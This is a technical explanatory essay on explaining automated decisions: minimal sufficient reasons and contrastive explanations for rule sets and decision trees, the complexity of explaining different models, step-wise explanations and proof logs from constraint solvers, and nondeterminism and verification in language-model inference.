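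Rudin's list passes, though checking it takes more effort than its length suggests. For a 19-year-old woman with one prior offence, none of the first three rules applies, so a log would show only the default, "no arrest". Working through the rules shows that a woman with one prior offence gets this prediction at any age, so her age makes no difference, although two of the rules mention age. The log would be identical for a 30-year-old man with one prior offence, but the reason is his age and record, and his sex makes no difference. A careful reader can work this out for a list of four lines, but probably couldn't if the list had forty.

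"A woman with one prior offence gets 'no arrest' at any age" omits most of the model but is exactly true of it, so Rudin's objection to imitations doesn't apply to reasons of this kind. Rudin describes a similar reason herself. A lender with hundreds of rules for refusing loans could show an applicant just one that applies to her, because that rule would lead to a refusal whatever the rest of her credit history. The two sides therefore disagree less about what a good explanation is than about whether people can find one without help.

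### Calculating the two kinds of reason

Sufficient reasons and contrastive explanations have short formal definitions. Let κ(x) be the system's outcome for a case x, and let v be the case that someone wants explained. A set S of facts is sufficient if the outcome can't change while those facts stay the same:

> For every case x: if xᵢ = vᵢ for all i in S, then κ(x) = κ(v).

A set Y of facts can alter the outcome if some case differs from v only within Y and has another outcome:

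> For some case x: xᵢ = vᵢ for all i outside Y, and κ(x) ≠ κ(v).

A contrastive explanation is a set of the second sort from which nobody can drop a fact.

The refused applicant, with a low income (L), a recent job (J) and high debt (D), has the minimal sufficient reasons {L, J} and {D} and the contrastive explanations {D, L} and {D, J}. By the first formula, {D} is sufficient because all four combinations of L and J lead to a refusal while D stays true, and {L, J} needs both facts because an applicant with acceptable debt and only one of the other two problems gets the loan.

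Anyone who has one of these lists can work out the other. A contrastive explanation must contain at least one fact from every sufficient reason, because any sufficient reason left untouched would still guarantee the refusal. A sufficient reason must likewise contain at least one fact from every contrastive explanation. If it shared none with one of them, someone could hold the reason fixed and still reverse the refusal by changing the facts in that explanation.

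A *hitting set* for a collection of sets shares at least one member with every set in the collection. The contrastive explanations are exactly the minimal hitting sets of the minimal sufficient reasons, and vice versa. In the loan case, taking one fact from {L, J} and one from {D} gives {D, L} or {D, J}.

A program can find one minimal sufficient reason by deletion. It starts with all the facts and removes each in turn. If the remaining facts still guarantee the outcome, it leaves that fact out, and otherwise it puts the fact back. Marques-Silva points out that this takes only one check per fact, although the number of possible subsets is exponential. For the refused applicant, removing L and then J leaves {D}, while removing D first leaves {L, J}, so the reason the applicant receives depends on the order of removal. Each check, usually run by a solver, searches for a counterexample, which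 is a case that shares the remaining facts but has a different outcome. The same procedure can shrink a set of conflicting constraints to a minimal unsatisfiable subset.

### From a possible change to a guaranteed one

A contrastive explanation identifies facts whose change can alter the outcome, but not every change to them will. If the facts are amounts, paying off one dollar of debt changes the debt but not the decision. *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* (Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva, 2026) defines a stronger kind of explanation. It gives new values for some facts, specifies others that must stay the same, and guarantees a different outcome whatever happens to the rest. The lender could tell the refused applicant that it will grant the loan if their debt is acceptable and their income is adequate, even if their job changes too.

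Rudin has a different complaint about such explanations, which is that the smallest change may not be the easiest for the person who has to make it. Saving money is easier than finding a better job for some applicants but not for others, and a lender rarely knows which is easier for a given applicant. A formal guarantee doesn't solve this, but a full list of contrastive explanations at least lets the applicant choose. In a larger system, the list may be too long to be useful.

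The answers also depend on how someone describes the facts. The applicant from the earlier example earns 21,000 a year, started work five months ago and owes 14,000. If only Rules 1 and 2 applied, a raise to 28,000 would be enough. The lender counts debt as high when it exceeds half the yearly income, so the raise would remove both the low income and the high debt, although the labels suggest that the applicant has to fix two things.

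| Facts given as | Minimal sufficient reasons | Contrastive explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Labels L, J, D | {L, J}, {D} | {D, L}, {D, J} |
| Amounts | {income, job}, {income, debt} | {income}, {job, debt} |

A debt of 14,000 alone doesn't guarantee a refusal, because a richer applicant could owe the same amount and get the loan. Both rows are correct, but the second would be more useful to the applicant. Siala and colleagues also let users supply "background knowledge" about how facts are linked, for example that an unemployed person can't have a salary above 50,000, so that the solver ignores impossible cases.

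### When the conditions of the fired rule are enough

Siala and colleagues prove that a reader can skip these calculations for some rule sets. If the rules test whether facts have particular values, and the set has no negative overlap and no redundant conditions, the conditions of the fired rule are a minimal sufficient reason.

When rules overlap, the rule that fired may not give the full reason for a decision. Suppose the lender puts Rule 3, which grants the loan to ten-year customers, first in an ordered list. If Rule 1 then refuses a newer customer, the full reason must include that the customer has been with the lender for less than ten years, which Rule 1 doesn't mention.

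Longer lists can be more confusing. In one that Marques-Silva and Ignatiev analyse, a sufficient reason has to include a fact that stops an earlier rule from applying, but it can leave out one of the fired rule's conditions, because if that condition failed, a later rule would give the same decision.

Decision trees avoid overlap, since each case follows only one path, but they often have redundant conditions. The lender could turn its two refusal rules into this tree:

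- Is the income low?
  - **No:** is the debt high? If yes, refuse. If no, grant.
  - **Yes:** is the job recent?
    - **Yes:** refuse.
    - **No:** is the debt high? If yes, refuse. If no, grant.

An applicant with a low income, an established job and high debt answers all three questions, although high debt alone guarantees refusal. Putting the debt question first would shorten this path, but an applicant with acceptable debt, a low income and an established job would still answer three questions, even though debt and job are enough to decide the outcome.

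The number of unnecessary tests on a path can grow without limit. Suppose the lender considers 19 minor problems instead of income and job, and refuses anyone who has high debt or all 19 problems. One possible tree checks the minor problems in order, and checks debt as soon as it reaches a problem the applicant doesn't have. If an applicant has high debt and every minor problem except the nineteenth, the tree checks 20 facts, although high debt alone guarantees the refusal. Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2022) prove in *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees* that, for any number of facts, some tree has a path that tests all of them when one would be enough.

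Izza and colleagues also prove that better trees don't remove the problem. The smallest tree for this policy tests debt first and then checks for each minor problem once. If an applicant has acceptable debt and lacks only the nineteenth problem, the tree still tests 20 facts, although two of them guarantee the loan. Marques-Silva gives the example of a tic-tac-toe tree produced by an algorithm for finding optimal trees. Six of its eight paths test unnecessary facts, and one tests five when two are enough.

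A program can remove this redundancy from trees quickly. It lists every path that leads to a different outcome and notes which of the applicant's facts block that path. A sufficient reason must include at least one blocking fact for each of these paths. In the small loan tree, two paths end in a grant and both require acceptable debt, so high debt blocks both and is a sufficient reason by itself. The method runs in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the tree's size, and it took negligible time in the experiments by Izza and colleagues. The method finds a reason with no unnecessary facts, though not always the shortest one.

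Marques-Silva acknowledges that a redundant explanation isn't false, but argues that if redundancy never mattered, a list of every input would count as an explanation. Izza and colleagues worry that irrelevant conditions could distract a doctor from the symptoms that decided a diagnosis. This concern seems serious for a path of 20 tests but minor for a path of three.

The 2022 survey *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* goes further and questions whether learning optimal interpretable models has much practical relevance. This is too strong, because programs can explain such models efficiently, which Marques-Silva and Ignatiev count as an advantage.

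### How often learned rules pass

Siala and colleagues tested whether popular tools produce rules that meet the two conditions. Orange and Boomer learn sets of rules, while scikit-learn and Interpretable AI learn decision trees. The researchers tested Boomer on its default datasets and the other tools on datasets from a public collection at the University of California, Irvine, chosen by fixed criteria such as having at least 100 cases. They used a SAT solver, with a limit of one hour per model, to check whether any case could satisfy two rules with different outcomes and whether any condition within a rule was redundant.

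A condition can be redundant in two ways. It may follow from the rule's other conditions. For example, if only adults have salaries, a rule that requires a salary doesn't also need to require an age above 10. A condition is also redundant if dropping it would extend the rule only to cases that other rules with the same outcome already cover. The researchers call this second kind global redundancy, and the job question in the small loan tree is an example.

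| Tool | Models | Average number of rules | Pairs with negative overlap | Globally redundant conditions, in models with any |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orange | 127 | 175 | 50% | about 0% |
| Boomer | 180 | 97 | 99% | about 0% |
| scikit-learn, classification trees | 196 | 35 | none | 33% |
| Interpretable AI, classification trees | 177 | 17 | none | 10% |

The overlap column covers only pairs of rules with different outcomes, and the averages exclude models that exceeded the time limit. Global redundancy appeared in 175 of the scikit-learn trees and 135 of the Interpretable AI trees. The rule sets mostly fail the first condition and the trees mostly fail the second, so a reader can't safely assume with any of these tools that the rule that fired is a minimal sufficient reason.

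The solver counts two rules as overlapping if both could apply to the same imaginable person, even if no such person ever turns up. Two short rules about different facts, such as one about age and one about debt, almost always pass this test. The overlap percentages therefore measure how rarely someone can interpret a rule without looking at the others, and are a poor guide to how many real cases receive conflicting verdicts.

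Boomer also produces overlap on purpose. It uses boosting, which combines many weak rules into one accurate prediction, so several rules normally contribute to each case. Siala and colleagues accept that this improves accuracy and object only that it makes reasons hard to compute. A Boomer model looks like a list of if-then rules but works more like a points table with about a hundred entries.

The same group of researchers has found evidence that supports Rudin's distrust of approximate explanations. Anchors, a popular tool, explains a black box's prediction with a rule that is supposed to guarantee the prediction whatever the other inputs are. Marques-Silva reports a check of these rules against boosted-tree models. The share of rules that did not guarantee the prediction was 80.5% on a dataset about income, 99.4% on one about reoffending and 3.0% on one about lending. The check treated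 every combination of inputs as possible, and the rules did better on average in later tests that excluded unrealistic combinations.

### How hard different models are to explain

A solver can, at least in principle, compute exact reasons for neural networks too, so rules and networks may differ only in how much computation this takes. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) compares trees, single neurons and multilayer networks by how hard it is for a computer to answer four questions about them.

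| Question | Decision tree | Single neuron | Multilayer network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can changing at most *k* facts alter the outcome? | polynomial | polynomial | NP-complete |
| Do these facts guarantee the outcome? | polynomial | polynomial | coNP-complete |
| Is there a sufficient reason with at most *k* facts? | NP-complete | polynomial | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| How many cases with these facts get a positive outcome? | polynomial | #P-complete | #P-complete |

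For an NP-complete problem, a computer can quickly check a proposed answer, but no known method finds one quickly in every case. For a coNP-complete problem, it can quickly check a counterexample. Researchers believe Σ₂ᵖ-complete problems are even harder. #P-complete problems involve counting solutions instead of finding one.

The network is never easier to explain than the other two, and usually harder, which supports the common view. But whether the tree or the neuron is easier depends on the question. To find the shortest sufficient reason for a neuron's decision, a program ranks the facts by how much they push towards the outcome, then keeps them in that order until the rest can't reverse it. In the loan neuron, debt alone reaches the threshold, so the answer is {D}. No similarly quick method is known for trees. A program can quickly remove unnecessary facts from a path, but that might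 leave {L, J} when {D} is shorter.

Decision lists are harder than either, even though they are only if-then rules applied in order. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev prove that deciding whether *any* change of facts could alter a decision list's outcome is NP-complete. On that question, a readable list can be as hard to analyse as a multilayer network, so "rule-based" is too broad a category for claims about how easily people can explain a system.

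Depth also matters among networks. Barceló and colleagues show that finding small changes is harder for networks of 36 layers than for networks of 6, under a standard kind of assumption in complexity theory and with limits on the size of the weights. Later papers extended this kind of analysis to combinations of models (*What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?*, 2025), models that add up a separate contribution from each input (*Additive Models Explained*, 2025), and explanations that consider only realistic inputs (*Hard to Explain*, 2024).

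All of these are worst-case results, so they show that some models of a given type are too hard for any known method to explain, but not that a particular lender's model is. *Logic-Based Explainability* (Marques-Silva, 2024) compares the situation to the simplex algorithm, a standard method for planning problems that can take exponential time but rarely does in practice. Much the same is true of SAT solvers, and programs based on them can explain many decision lists efficiently.

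In 2023, Marques-Silva still listed neural networks among the models for which exact methods did not scale well. In 2026, Ignatiev and colleagues reported that their guaranteed counterfactuals were practical to compute for a set of benchmark networks and tree ensembles. This is progress, but it doesn't show that the method would work on a network with 50 million parameters.

A polynomial-time result can also make a model look better than it is, because the time depends on the model's size, and a tree may need to be enormous to express a simple idea. Sheh and Monteath give the example of a boundary at *y* = *x*. Suppose a lender refuses anyone whose debt exceeds their income. A single neuron can do this by subtracting income from debt. An ordinary decision tree can only compare one amount at a time with a fixed number, so it must approximate the diagonal with a staircase.

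If both amounts run from 0 to 100,000 and each step is 1,000 wide, the tree has 200 endpoints. It still misclassifies about one case in 400 if the cases are spread evenly, and halving that error takes twice as many steps. Sheh and Monteath consider the resulting rules to be as uninformative to a person as a neural network's weights.

The explanations for individual decisions would still look excellent. A refused applicant might learn that an income below 42,000 and a debt above 41,500 guarantee a refusal. This reason is short, exactly true of the tree, and free of unnecessary facts, but it would not show the applicant that the lender was simply comparing debt with income.

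## How a constraint solver justifies its answer

A rule engine's log can at least include a rule that produced the outcome, but no single rule produces a constraint solver's answer. Each condition the user sets may leave thousands of possible answers on its own, so the result follows only from the conditions combined.

Suppose a clinic has one scanner and one treatment room and divides the day into quarter-hour slots. Anna needs a scan of three slots and then a treatment of four. Ben needs a scan of four slots and then a treatment of five. The clinic gives the solver four constraints:

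- *Anna's order*: her treatment can't start until her scan is over.
- *Ben's order*: his treatment can't start until his scan is over.
- *Scanner*: the scanner takes one patient at a time.
- *Room*: the treatment room takes one patient at a time.

No appointment may start after slot 9, and the clinic wants the last one to start as early as possible. *Using Certifying Constraint Solvers for Generating Step-wise Explanations* (Bleukx, Flippo and colleagues, 2025) works through a version of this problem with machines and jobs.

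The solver begins with *propagation*, which means using one constraint at a time to remove start times that can't work. Anna's treatment has to start by slot 9 and her scan takes three slots, so her scan has to start by slot 6. Ben's treatment can't start before slot 4. After a few such steps, propagation can't remove any more start times, because either patient could still go first on the scanner and in the room.

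The solver then has to guess, a step programmers call *search*. Suppose it tries scanning Ben first. Anna's scan then can't start before slot 4, and her treatment can't start before slot 7. If her treatment came before Ben's, his would start at slot 11 at the earliest, which is too late. Ben's treatment must therefore come first. It occupies the room from slot 4 until slot 9, when Anna's can start, which gives a valid timetable.

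To find a better one, the solver adds a constraint that every appointment must start by slot 8. This clashes with the guess, which pushed Anna's treatment to slot 9. The clash is called a *conflict*, and the solver works back through its steps to find the cause. Here the cause is the guess, so the solver stores "Anna is scanned first" as a new constraint, called a *learned clause*. If the solver had earlier guessed which of two nurses would be on duty, the clause would not include the choice of nurse, so the solver would not repeat the same failure with the other nurse.

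| Timetable | Anna's scan | Anna's treatment | Ben's scan | Ben's treatment | Last start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ben scanned first | 4 | 9 | 0 | 4 | 9 |
| Anna scanned first | 0 | 3 | 3 | 7 | 7 |

With Anna first, the solver finds a timetable whose last appointment starts at slot 7. It then requires the last appointment to start by slot 6, and propagation reaches a contradiction that doesn't depend on any guess, so slot 7 is the best possible.

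### Which constraints conflict

The clinic's manager may want to know why slot 6 is impossible. A log could list every "active" constraint, meaning each one that removed a start time during the run. All four constraints are active in the proof that Bleukx and colleagues print for this problem, but the contradiction needs only three. The solver used *Room* to work out that Ben's treatment would have to start by slot 1, although the limit of slot 6 was already enough to rule it out.

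A *minimal unsatisfiable subset* is a set of constraints that cannot all hold together, but can once any one of them is gone. It does for a conflict what a minimal sufficient reason does for a classifier's decision, and a program can find one by the same kind of deletion:

| Constraint the program removes | Can every appointment now start by slot 6? | What the program does |
|---|---|---|
| *Scanner* | no | leaves it out |
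| *Room* | yes | puts it back |
| *Anna's order* | yes | puts it back |
| *Ben's order* | yes | puts it back |

The result is *Room* with the two order constraints. Anna's treatment can't start before slot 3, and Ben's can't start before slot 4, so whoever waits for the room starts at slot 7 or later. If the program had tried removing *Room* first, it would have ended with *Scanner* and the two order constraints instead.

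Both sets are correct, but a manager who saw only one of them could be misled. She might buy a second scanner, and the timetable would still be impossible because of the room. She would need a second scanner and a second room, or permission to treat one of the patients before the scan. In larger problems, the number of minimal unsatisfiable subsets can grow exponentially with the number of constraints, so a full list may be impractical to compute.

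The explanation also depends on which constraints someone has chosen to leave open to question. Bleukx and colleagues divide constraints into soft ones, which can appear in a minimal unsatisfiable subset, and hard ones, which the program takes as given. The clinic's limit of slot 6 was a hard constraint in this example, so it appears in neither set, and the manager would not learn from either one that one more slot would solve the problem.

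### Why this timetable and not another

A list of the constraints that the clinic's best timetable meets wouldn't tell Ben why his scan comes second, because many worse timetables also meet all four. *Exploiting Constraint Reasoning to Build Graphical Explanations for Mixed-Integer Linear Programming* (Lera-Leri, Bistaffa and colleagues, 2025) answers such questions by turning them into constraints. "Why am I not first?" becomes "Ben is scanned first". The program adds this to the clinic's constraints and also requires the new timetable to be at least as good as the best one, which means that every appointment must start by slot 7.

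These constraints can't all hold, and a minimal unsatisfiable subset of them gives the answer. If Ben goes first, Anna's treatment can't start before slot 7 and Ben's can't start before slot 4. The treatments share a room, so one of them has to start at slot 9 or later. The program fills in a sentence template for each constraint in the subset and draws lines between constraints that share a variable. In tests on 1,440 project schedules, it produced more than three quarters of its explanations in under a minute, with a median of 3.3 seconds. It was much slower on some auctions, where explaining the result took 20 times as long as finding it.

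A request from Ben could be impossible, possible but worse, or possible and equally good. He couldn't start treatment at slot 2 under any timetable, because his scan alone takes four slots. He could be first on the scanner, but then the last appointment would start half an hour later. In that case he can reasonably dispute the clinic's goal as well as its constraints, and ask why the last start matters more than his own wait. Lera-Leri and colleagues leave out how much worse the alternative is, because research on explanation suggests that people prefer reasons to numbers. The number seems worth giving to Ben, though, because he may feel differently about losing his place to save the clinic half an hour than to save it one minute.

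Now suppose Ben's appointments are as short as Anna's. The last appointment then starts at slot 7 whoever goes first. A timetable with Ben first is just as good, so his question produces no conflict and there is no minimal unsatisfiable subset to report. The clinic's constraints don't require Anna to go first, and the solver may have put her there because her name came earlier in the file. A proof that the timetable is optimal doesn't explain to Ben why Anna goes first, since it would support the opposite order equally well.

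*Certified Branch-and-Bound MaxSAT Solving* (Vandesande, Coll and Bogaerts, 2025) lists matching kidney donors with recipients among the uses of solvers. If two sets of transplants were equally good by the official criteria, the order of names in a file could determine who received a kidney. An accurate explanation to a patient who missed out would be that the criteria did not determine the choice. An organisation can avoid this by having the solver look for equally good answers, settling any tie by a published rule or a lottery, and recording that it did so.

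### Proof logs and their checkers

All these explanations assume that the solver is right. Vandesande and colleagues cite many reports of solvers that returned answers breaking the constraints, or wrongly claimed that an answer was optimal or that none existed. Programmers keep adding intricate techniques to make solvers faster, and these techniques introduce bugs. Programmers could prove mathematically that a solver's code is correct, but verified solvers are often slower.

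Anyone can check a proposed solution by substituting its values into the constraints. This doesn't work for a claim that no solution exists, or that none is better than the one found. Many solvers therefore write a *proof log*, a record of their inferences, which a separate program called a checker tests line by line. The checker can be simple because it doesn't search, and for several formats researchers have proved mathematically that the checker is correct.

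One line in the clinic's log would be the learned clause "Anna is scanned first". A checker can test it by assuming the opposite and propagating. If this leads to a contradiction, the checker accepts the line, and later lines may rely on it. A log that ends in an obvious falsehood, such as 0 ≥ 1, proves that the constraints can't all hold.

| Format | Problems it suits | What a line records |
|---|---|---|
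| DRAT | true-or-false variables (SAT) | a clause that the solver adds or deletes |
| VeriPB | inequalities between sums of 0/1 variables, including optimisation | a new inequality and how to derive it, or a better answer |
| DRCP | whole-number variables, as in scheduling | what one constraint rules out, or a learned clause with the lines behind it |

VeriPB's arithmetic can be compact. Suppose a ward has three nurses, and at least one of each pair must work tonight. Let x, y and z each be 1 if that nurse works and 0 if not. Then x + y ≥ 1, y + z ≥ 1 and x + z ≥ 1. Adding the three gives 2x + 2y + 2z ≥ 3, and dividing by 2 gives x + y + z ≥ 1.5. Since the sum must be a whole number, at least two nurses must work.

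To prove that an answer is optimal, the solver logs each improvement it finds. The checker confirms that the new answer meets the constraints, then adds a constraint that any further answer must be strictly better. The clinic's log would contain the timetable ending at slot 9, the one ending at slot 7, and a contradiction derived from requiring an earlier finish, which proves that slot 7 is optimal.

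DRAT also lets a solver add clauses that do not follow from the constraints, provided that they can't eliminate every remaining answer. If Anna and Ben need identical appointments, for example, the solver may add a clause that puts Anna first. This is harmless when the question is whether any timetable exists, but it can also settle a tie between two people without anyone noticing, even though the log passes every check.

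An accepted proof guarantees that the answer is correct for the constraints in the file, however the solver found it. Green, Le Goues and Brown rely entirely on this guarantee in *The Case for Automated Hyperspecialization* (2026). They had an AI coding agent write hundreds of SAT solvers, each for one family of problems, at an average cost of $37. Nobody has to read or trust the code, because a formally verified checker tests every result. Compared with past competition winners, the specialised solvers were on average 12 times as fast without checking and five times as fast with it. A solver the researchers built from more than a hundred of these won the SAT track of the 2026 SAT Competition.

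Checking a proof can take longer than solving the problem. Vandesande and colleagues found that writing the proof log slowed their solver only slightly in most cases, but checking it remained a challenge. In *PBLEAN*, Szeider (2026) reports a problem about a network of 101 points that took 29 seconds to solve. Its proof had about 63,000 lines and took 200 seconds to check.

The best-known giant proof settles whether it is possible to colour every whole number red or blue so that no three numbers with a² + b² = c², such as 3, 4 and 5, all have the same colour. Heule, Kullmann and Marek (2016), in *Solving and Verifying the boolean Pythagorean Triples problem via Cube-and-Conquer*, showed that this is possible for the numbers up to 7,824 and impossible up to 7,825. They split the problem into a million cases, which 800 processor cores solved in about two days. The DRAT proof took up almost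 200 terabytes, and checking it took about 16,000 hours of processor time.

Every step of the answer has been checked, but no person could read it. Heule and colleagues describe such proofs as, from a human point of view, "a giant heap of random information". They found one readable fragment. Once someone fixes the colour of a single number, 5,180 and 5,865 have the same colour in every valid colouring up to 7,824, and 625 and 7,800 both have the other colour. But 5,180² + 5,865² and 625² + 7,800² both equal 7,825², so 7,825 cannot have either colour. A reader can follow this last step, but it takes a computer to show why those four numbers must have those colours.

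### From a proof to steps a person can follow

The clinic's conflict over slot 6 is small enough to explain in full:

1. Anna's treatment has to start by slot 6, so her scan has to start by slot 3 (*Anna's order*).
2. Ben's scan takes four slots and can't be over by then, so it has to follow hers, at slot 3 or later (*Scanner*).
3. Ben's treatment therefore can't start before slot 7 (*Ben's order*).

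In a *step-wise explanation*, each step combines a few of the user's own constraints with facts from earlier steps and draws a simple conclusion, such as the earliest time an appointment can start. *Preference Elicitation for Step-Wise Explanations in Logic Puzzles* (Foschini, Defresne et al., 2025) gives the example of a nurse on a night shift. The explanation might be that the other nurses had asked for earlier shifts and that the night shift needed a minimum number of staff.

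Earlier programs built these explanations by running a solver repeatedly to find each simple step. Bleukx and colleagues start from the DRCP proof that the solver has already written. For the clinic's problem, the proof has 14 lines, several of which would mean nothing to Anna or Ben. The solver in this example has no built-in way to express "one patient at a time", so the modelling software replaces *Scanner* with two simpler statements and an extra variable, x. If x is true, Anna's scan ends before Ben's starts, and if x is false, Ben's ends before Anna's starts.

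One line of the proof concludes that x, an auxiliary variable, is true. The conversion program deletes that line and moves the reasons for it into any later line that relied on it. The program can then put *Scanner* back in place of the solver's two statements. If it did this earlier, the line about x would no longer follow, because *Scanner* doesn't mention x.

The program also removes lines that later steps don't use, and lines that link several start times with "or". This reduces the clinic's proof to five steps. Minimising the reasons for each step, by searching for a minimal unsatisfiable subset, leaves the three above. Each deletion can make a later step harder by removing an intermediate result. In the worst case, only one step would remain, stating that a set of constraints conflicts.

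Bleukx and colleagues tested the method on 100 Sudoku puzzles with a planted mistake, 100 factory schedules with too little time, and 102 example models with a planted error such as a number off by one. The table gives averages for the puzzles and schedules.

| Method | Speed | Sudoku: steps | Sudoku: constraints in hardest step | Schedules: steps | Schedules: constraints in hardest step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
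| Earlier method | baseline | 37.2 | 1.2 | 2.1 | 1.0 |
| From the proof, basic version | about 100 times faster | 85.9 | 7.5 | 24.3 | 2.7 |
| From the proof, reasons minimised | about 10 times faster | 62.6 | 3.4 | 2.2 | 1.0 |

The method that is 100 times faster gives clearly worse explanations for Sudoku, where a reader may have to combine seven or eight constraints at once. Minimising the reasons partly fixes this. A few bad puzzles raise the average, but in more than half of the puzzles the minimised explanation never needs more than one constraint per step. For the schedules, minimising removes almost the whole difference. Even when the program could only drop reasons that the solver had listed, the average fell from 24.3 steps to 2.5, which is strong evidence that a list of active constraints includes many that an explanation doesn't need. The earlier method also ran out of time or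 memory on 29 of the 102 example models.

The number of constraints is only a rough guide to how hard an explanation is to understand. Foschini and colleagues show two ways to work out the same Sudoku digit, one using four known digits and three constraints, the other using eight known digits and one constraint. The first uses fewer digits and constraints in total, but they judge the second easier to understand. Their program learns these preferences from people's choices between pairs of explanations.

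A step-wise explanation correctly shows what follows from the user's constraints, but it is not a trace of how the solver reached its answer. In the minimised version, the program may justify a step with any of those constraints, including some that the solver did not use at that point. This is probably better for Ben than an execution trace, since he wants to know what prevents an earlier appointment and has no use for the solver's guesses.

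### Whether the constraints mean what their authors meant

A proof log covers only the constraints that the solver received. *Efficient Certified Resolution Proof Checking* (2016) describes a formally verified check of the Pythagorean triples result, and adds that the result holds "provided that its encoding as a propositional formula is correct". A mathematician can check that condition by reading the 19-line program that produced the formula. But a hospital's rota may involve hundreds of constraints, and software usually translates them into another form before the solver starts.

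Researchers have begun to check the translation too. Gocht, McCreesh and Nordström (2022) built a solver that records both the problem it solved and how it reached the solution. Szeider's system lets a mathematician prove that the solver's inequalities correctly express a problem stated in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics. In *RPX*, Bai, Zhu and colleagues (2026) check optimisation models that AI agents have rewritten to make them easier to solve. A rewrite that accidentally drops a constraint can look like a success because the solver finishes sooner. Their checker confirmed that the original and rewritten models had the same optimal value in all 240 test cases, but they note that translation from ordinary language needs separate validation.

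Van Caudenberg, Cantero and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Certifying Grounder*, log every step from a user's logical specification to the solver's input. Such a log can't catch errors in the specification itself, as one of their examples shows. The specification requires every pigeon to sit in a hole and allows at most one pigeon per hole. With two pigeons and one hole, this is impossible. But the specification doesn't state that a pigeon can't be a hole, so if the data also list one of the pigeons as a hole, the solver finds a place for both, and even a perfect translation would preserve that answer.

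No checker can compare a specification with an intention that nobody has written down. If Robodebt's designers had expressed income averaging as a constraint, a solver could have produced a valid proof for every unlawful debt. The clinic's proof has the same weakness. The best timetable starts Ben's treatment at slot 7, as soon as Anna's ends. If the room needs cleaning between patients but the constraints don't include cleaning time, Ben's treatment will start late, and the proof that slot 7 is optimal will still pass every check.

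## The complete arithmetic record of a neural network

A neural network can leave a record as exact as a solver's proof log, because it computes only with arithmetic. For the refused applicant, the lender's single neuron leaves only the sum 1 + 1 + 2 = 4, and anyone can repeat it by hand and reach the same decision.

A large language model uses the same kind of arithmetic to write text one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. Each token takes roughly two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, so a model with 70 billion parameters performs about 140 billion operations per token. A person checking one operation per second would need about 4,400 years to check a single token. If the model wrote a 500-token refusal letter and a program saved every result in two bytes, the log would fill 140 terabytes, somewhat less than the Pythagorean triples proof.

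A lender doesn't have to store all these results, because they follow from the weights, the prompt and the program. It could keep one copy of the weights (about 140 gigabytes) and a few kilobytes for each decision, then recompute any value when someone asks for it. A rule engine's complete record works the same way, with the rules stored once and the facts for each case. But recomputing works only if a second run produces the same numbers as the first, and with language models it often doesn't.

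### Why a second run can differ

The same input can produce different outputs partly because the program deliberately makes random choices. The network computes a probability for each possible next token, and the program usually uses these probabilities to pick one at random. An engineer can make the choices repeatable by recording the seed, the starting number from which the computer generates them. Setting the "temperature" to zero removes this randomness, because the program then always picks the most likely token.

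Even at temperature zero, the same inputs and weights can produce different answers, because rounding depends on the order of addition. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits and refuses a loan if a neuron's sum of 100, 0.4 and 0.4 is at least 101. If the computer starts with 100, it rounds 100.4 down to 100 after each addition and grants the loan. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100.8, rounds that up to 101 and refuses the loan.

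Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) tested how often a real system gives different answers to the same prompt. The researchers gave Qwen3-235B, a large open model, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. They diverged at the next token, where 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and the other eight as "New York City".

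Thinking Machines Lab found that a language model's arithmetic can vary between identical requests mainly because servers process several requests together in a batch. The size of the batch affects how the chip splits up long sums, which changes the order of addition. Many engineers had blamed the chip's parallel cores, which can finish their work in an unpredictable order, but the lab found that this hardly matters when a language model generates text. Repeating one multiplication on the same data gives the same bits every time. A customer's answer can therefore depend on how many other people are using the server at that moment, which the customer's own records won't show.

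The researchers fixed this by rewriting the kernels, the small programs that do the sums, so that they add in the same order whatever the batch size. All 1,000 answers were then identical. In a speed test on a smaller model, 1,000 short responses took 26 seconds with the usual software, 55 seconds with the first deterministic version and 42 seconds after the researchers improved one kernel.

By 2026, vLLM and SGLang, two widely used programs for running language models, offered a mode of this kind. In *Vosti*, Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) tested two configurations of each program, varying the batch and other things a server may change, such as how it splits a long prompt and whether it reuses stored results. On Llama 3.1 8B, three of the four configurations gave identical numbers in every comparison, but on Gemma 3 4B, all four produced mismatches in every type of test. The researchers'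 own engine matched in all 5,488 comparisons across seven models, and it comes with a machine-checked proof that these variations can't affect the result. It generates text faster than vLLM's deterministic mode but more slowly than either program's ordinary mode, and so far it runs on only one GPU.

Slower performance still discourages companies from using these modes. *LLM-42* (2026) found that a single request for a repeatable answer could force a whole batch onto slower kernels and cut the server's output by 56%, and suggested that this may be why deterministic inference is largely confined to debugging and verification. It proposes generating text with the fast kernels, then checking it and redoing any part that doesn't match. *CoRun* (2026) instead pads batches to a fixed shape, so that most of the fast kernels add numbers in a repeatable order.

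None of these methods makes a decision replayable for ever. Qin and colleagues' guarantee holds for one model on one type of hardware with one compiler version, so a lender who wants to rerun a refusal in 2028 would have to preserve all three. Exact replay is a useful test of a record, but it can't show that the system was working properly. Qin and colleagues note that an engine that always returned zeros would be perfectly deterministic.

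### Proving which model ran

A lender that rents its model from another company may not know which model made a decision. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) lists changes that save a provider money and that customers can't see, including switching to a smaller model at busy times, rounding the weights more coarsely, using a cheaper hidden prompt, and reusing a stored answer to a similar question. After such a change, a replay with the advertised model may fail even if the lender kept careful records.

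Cryptographic proofs of inference are meant to solve this problem. The provider first publishes a *commitment*, a code computed from the weights that it can't later claim came from different weights. With each answer, it then sends a proof that the committed weights produce this output from this prompt. The customer can check the proof without repeating the computation and, in some systems, without learning the weights.

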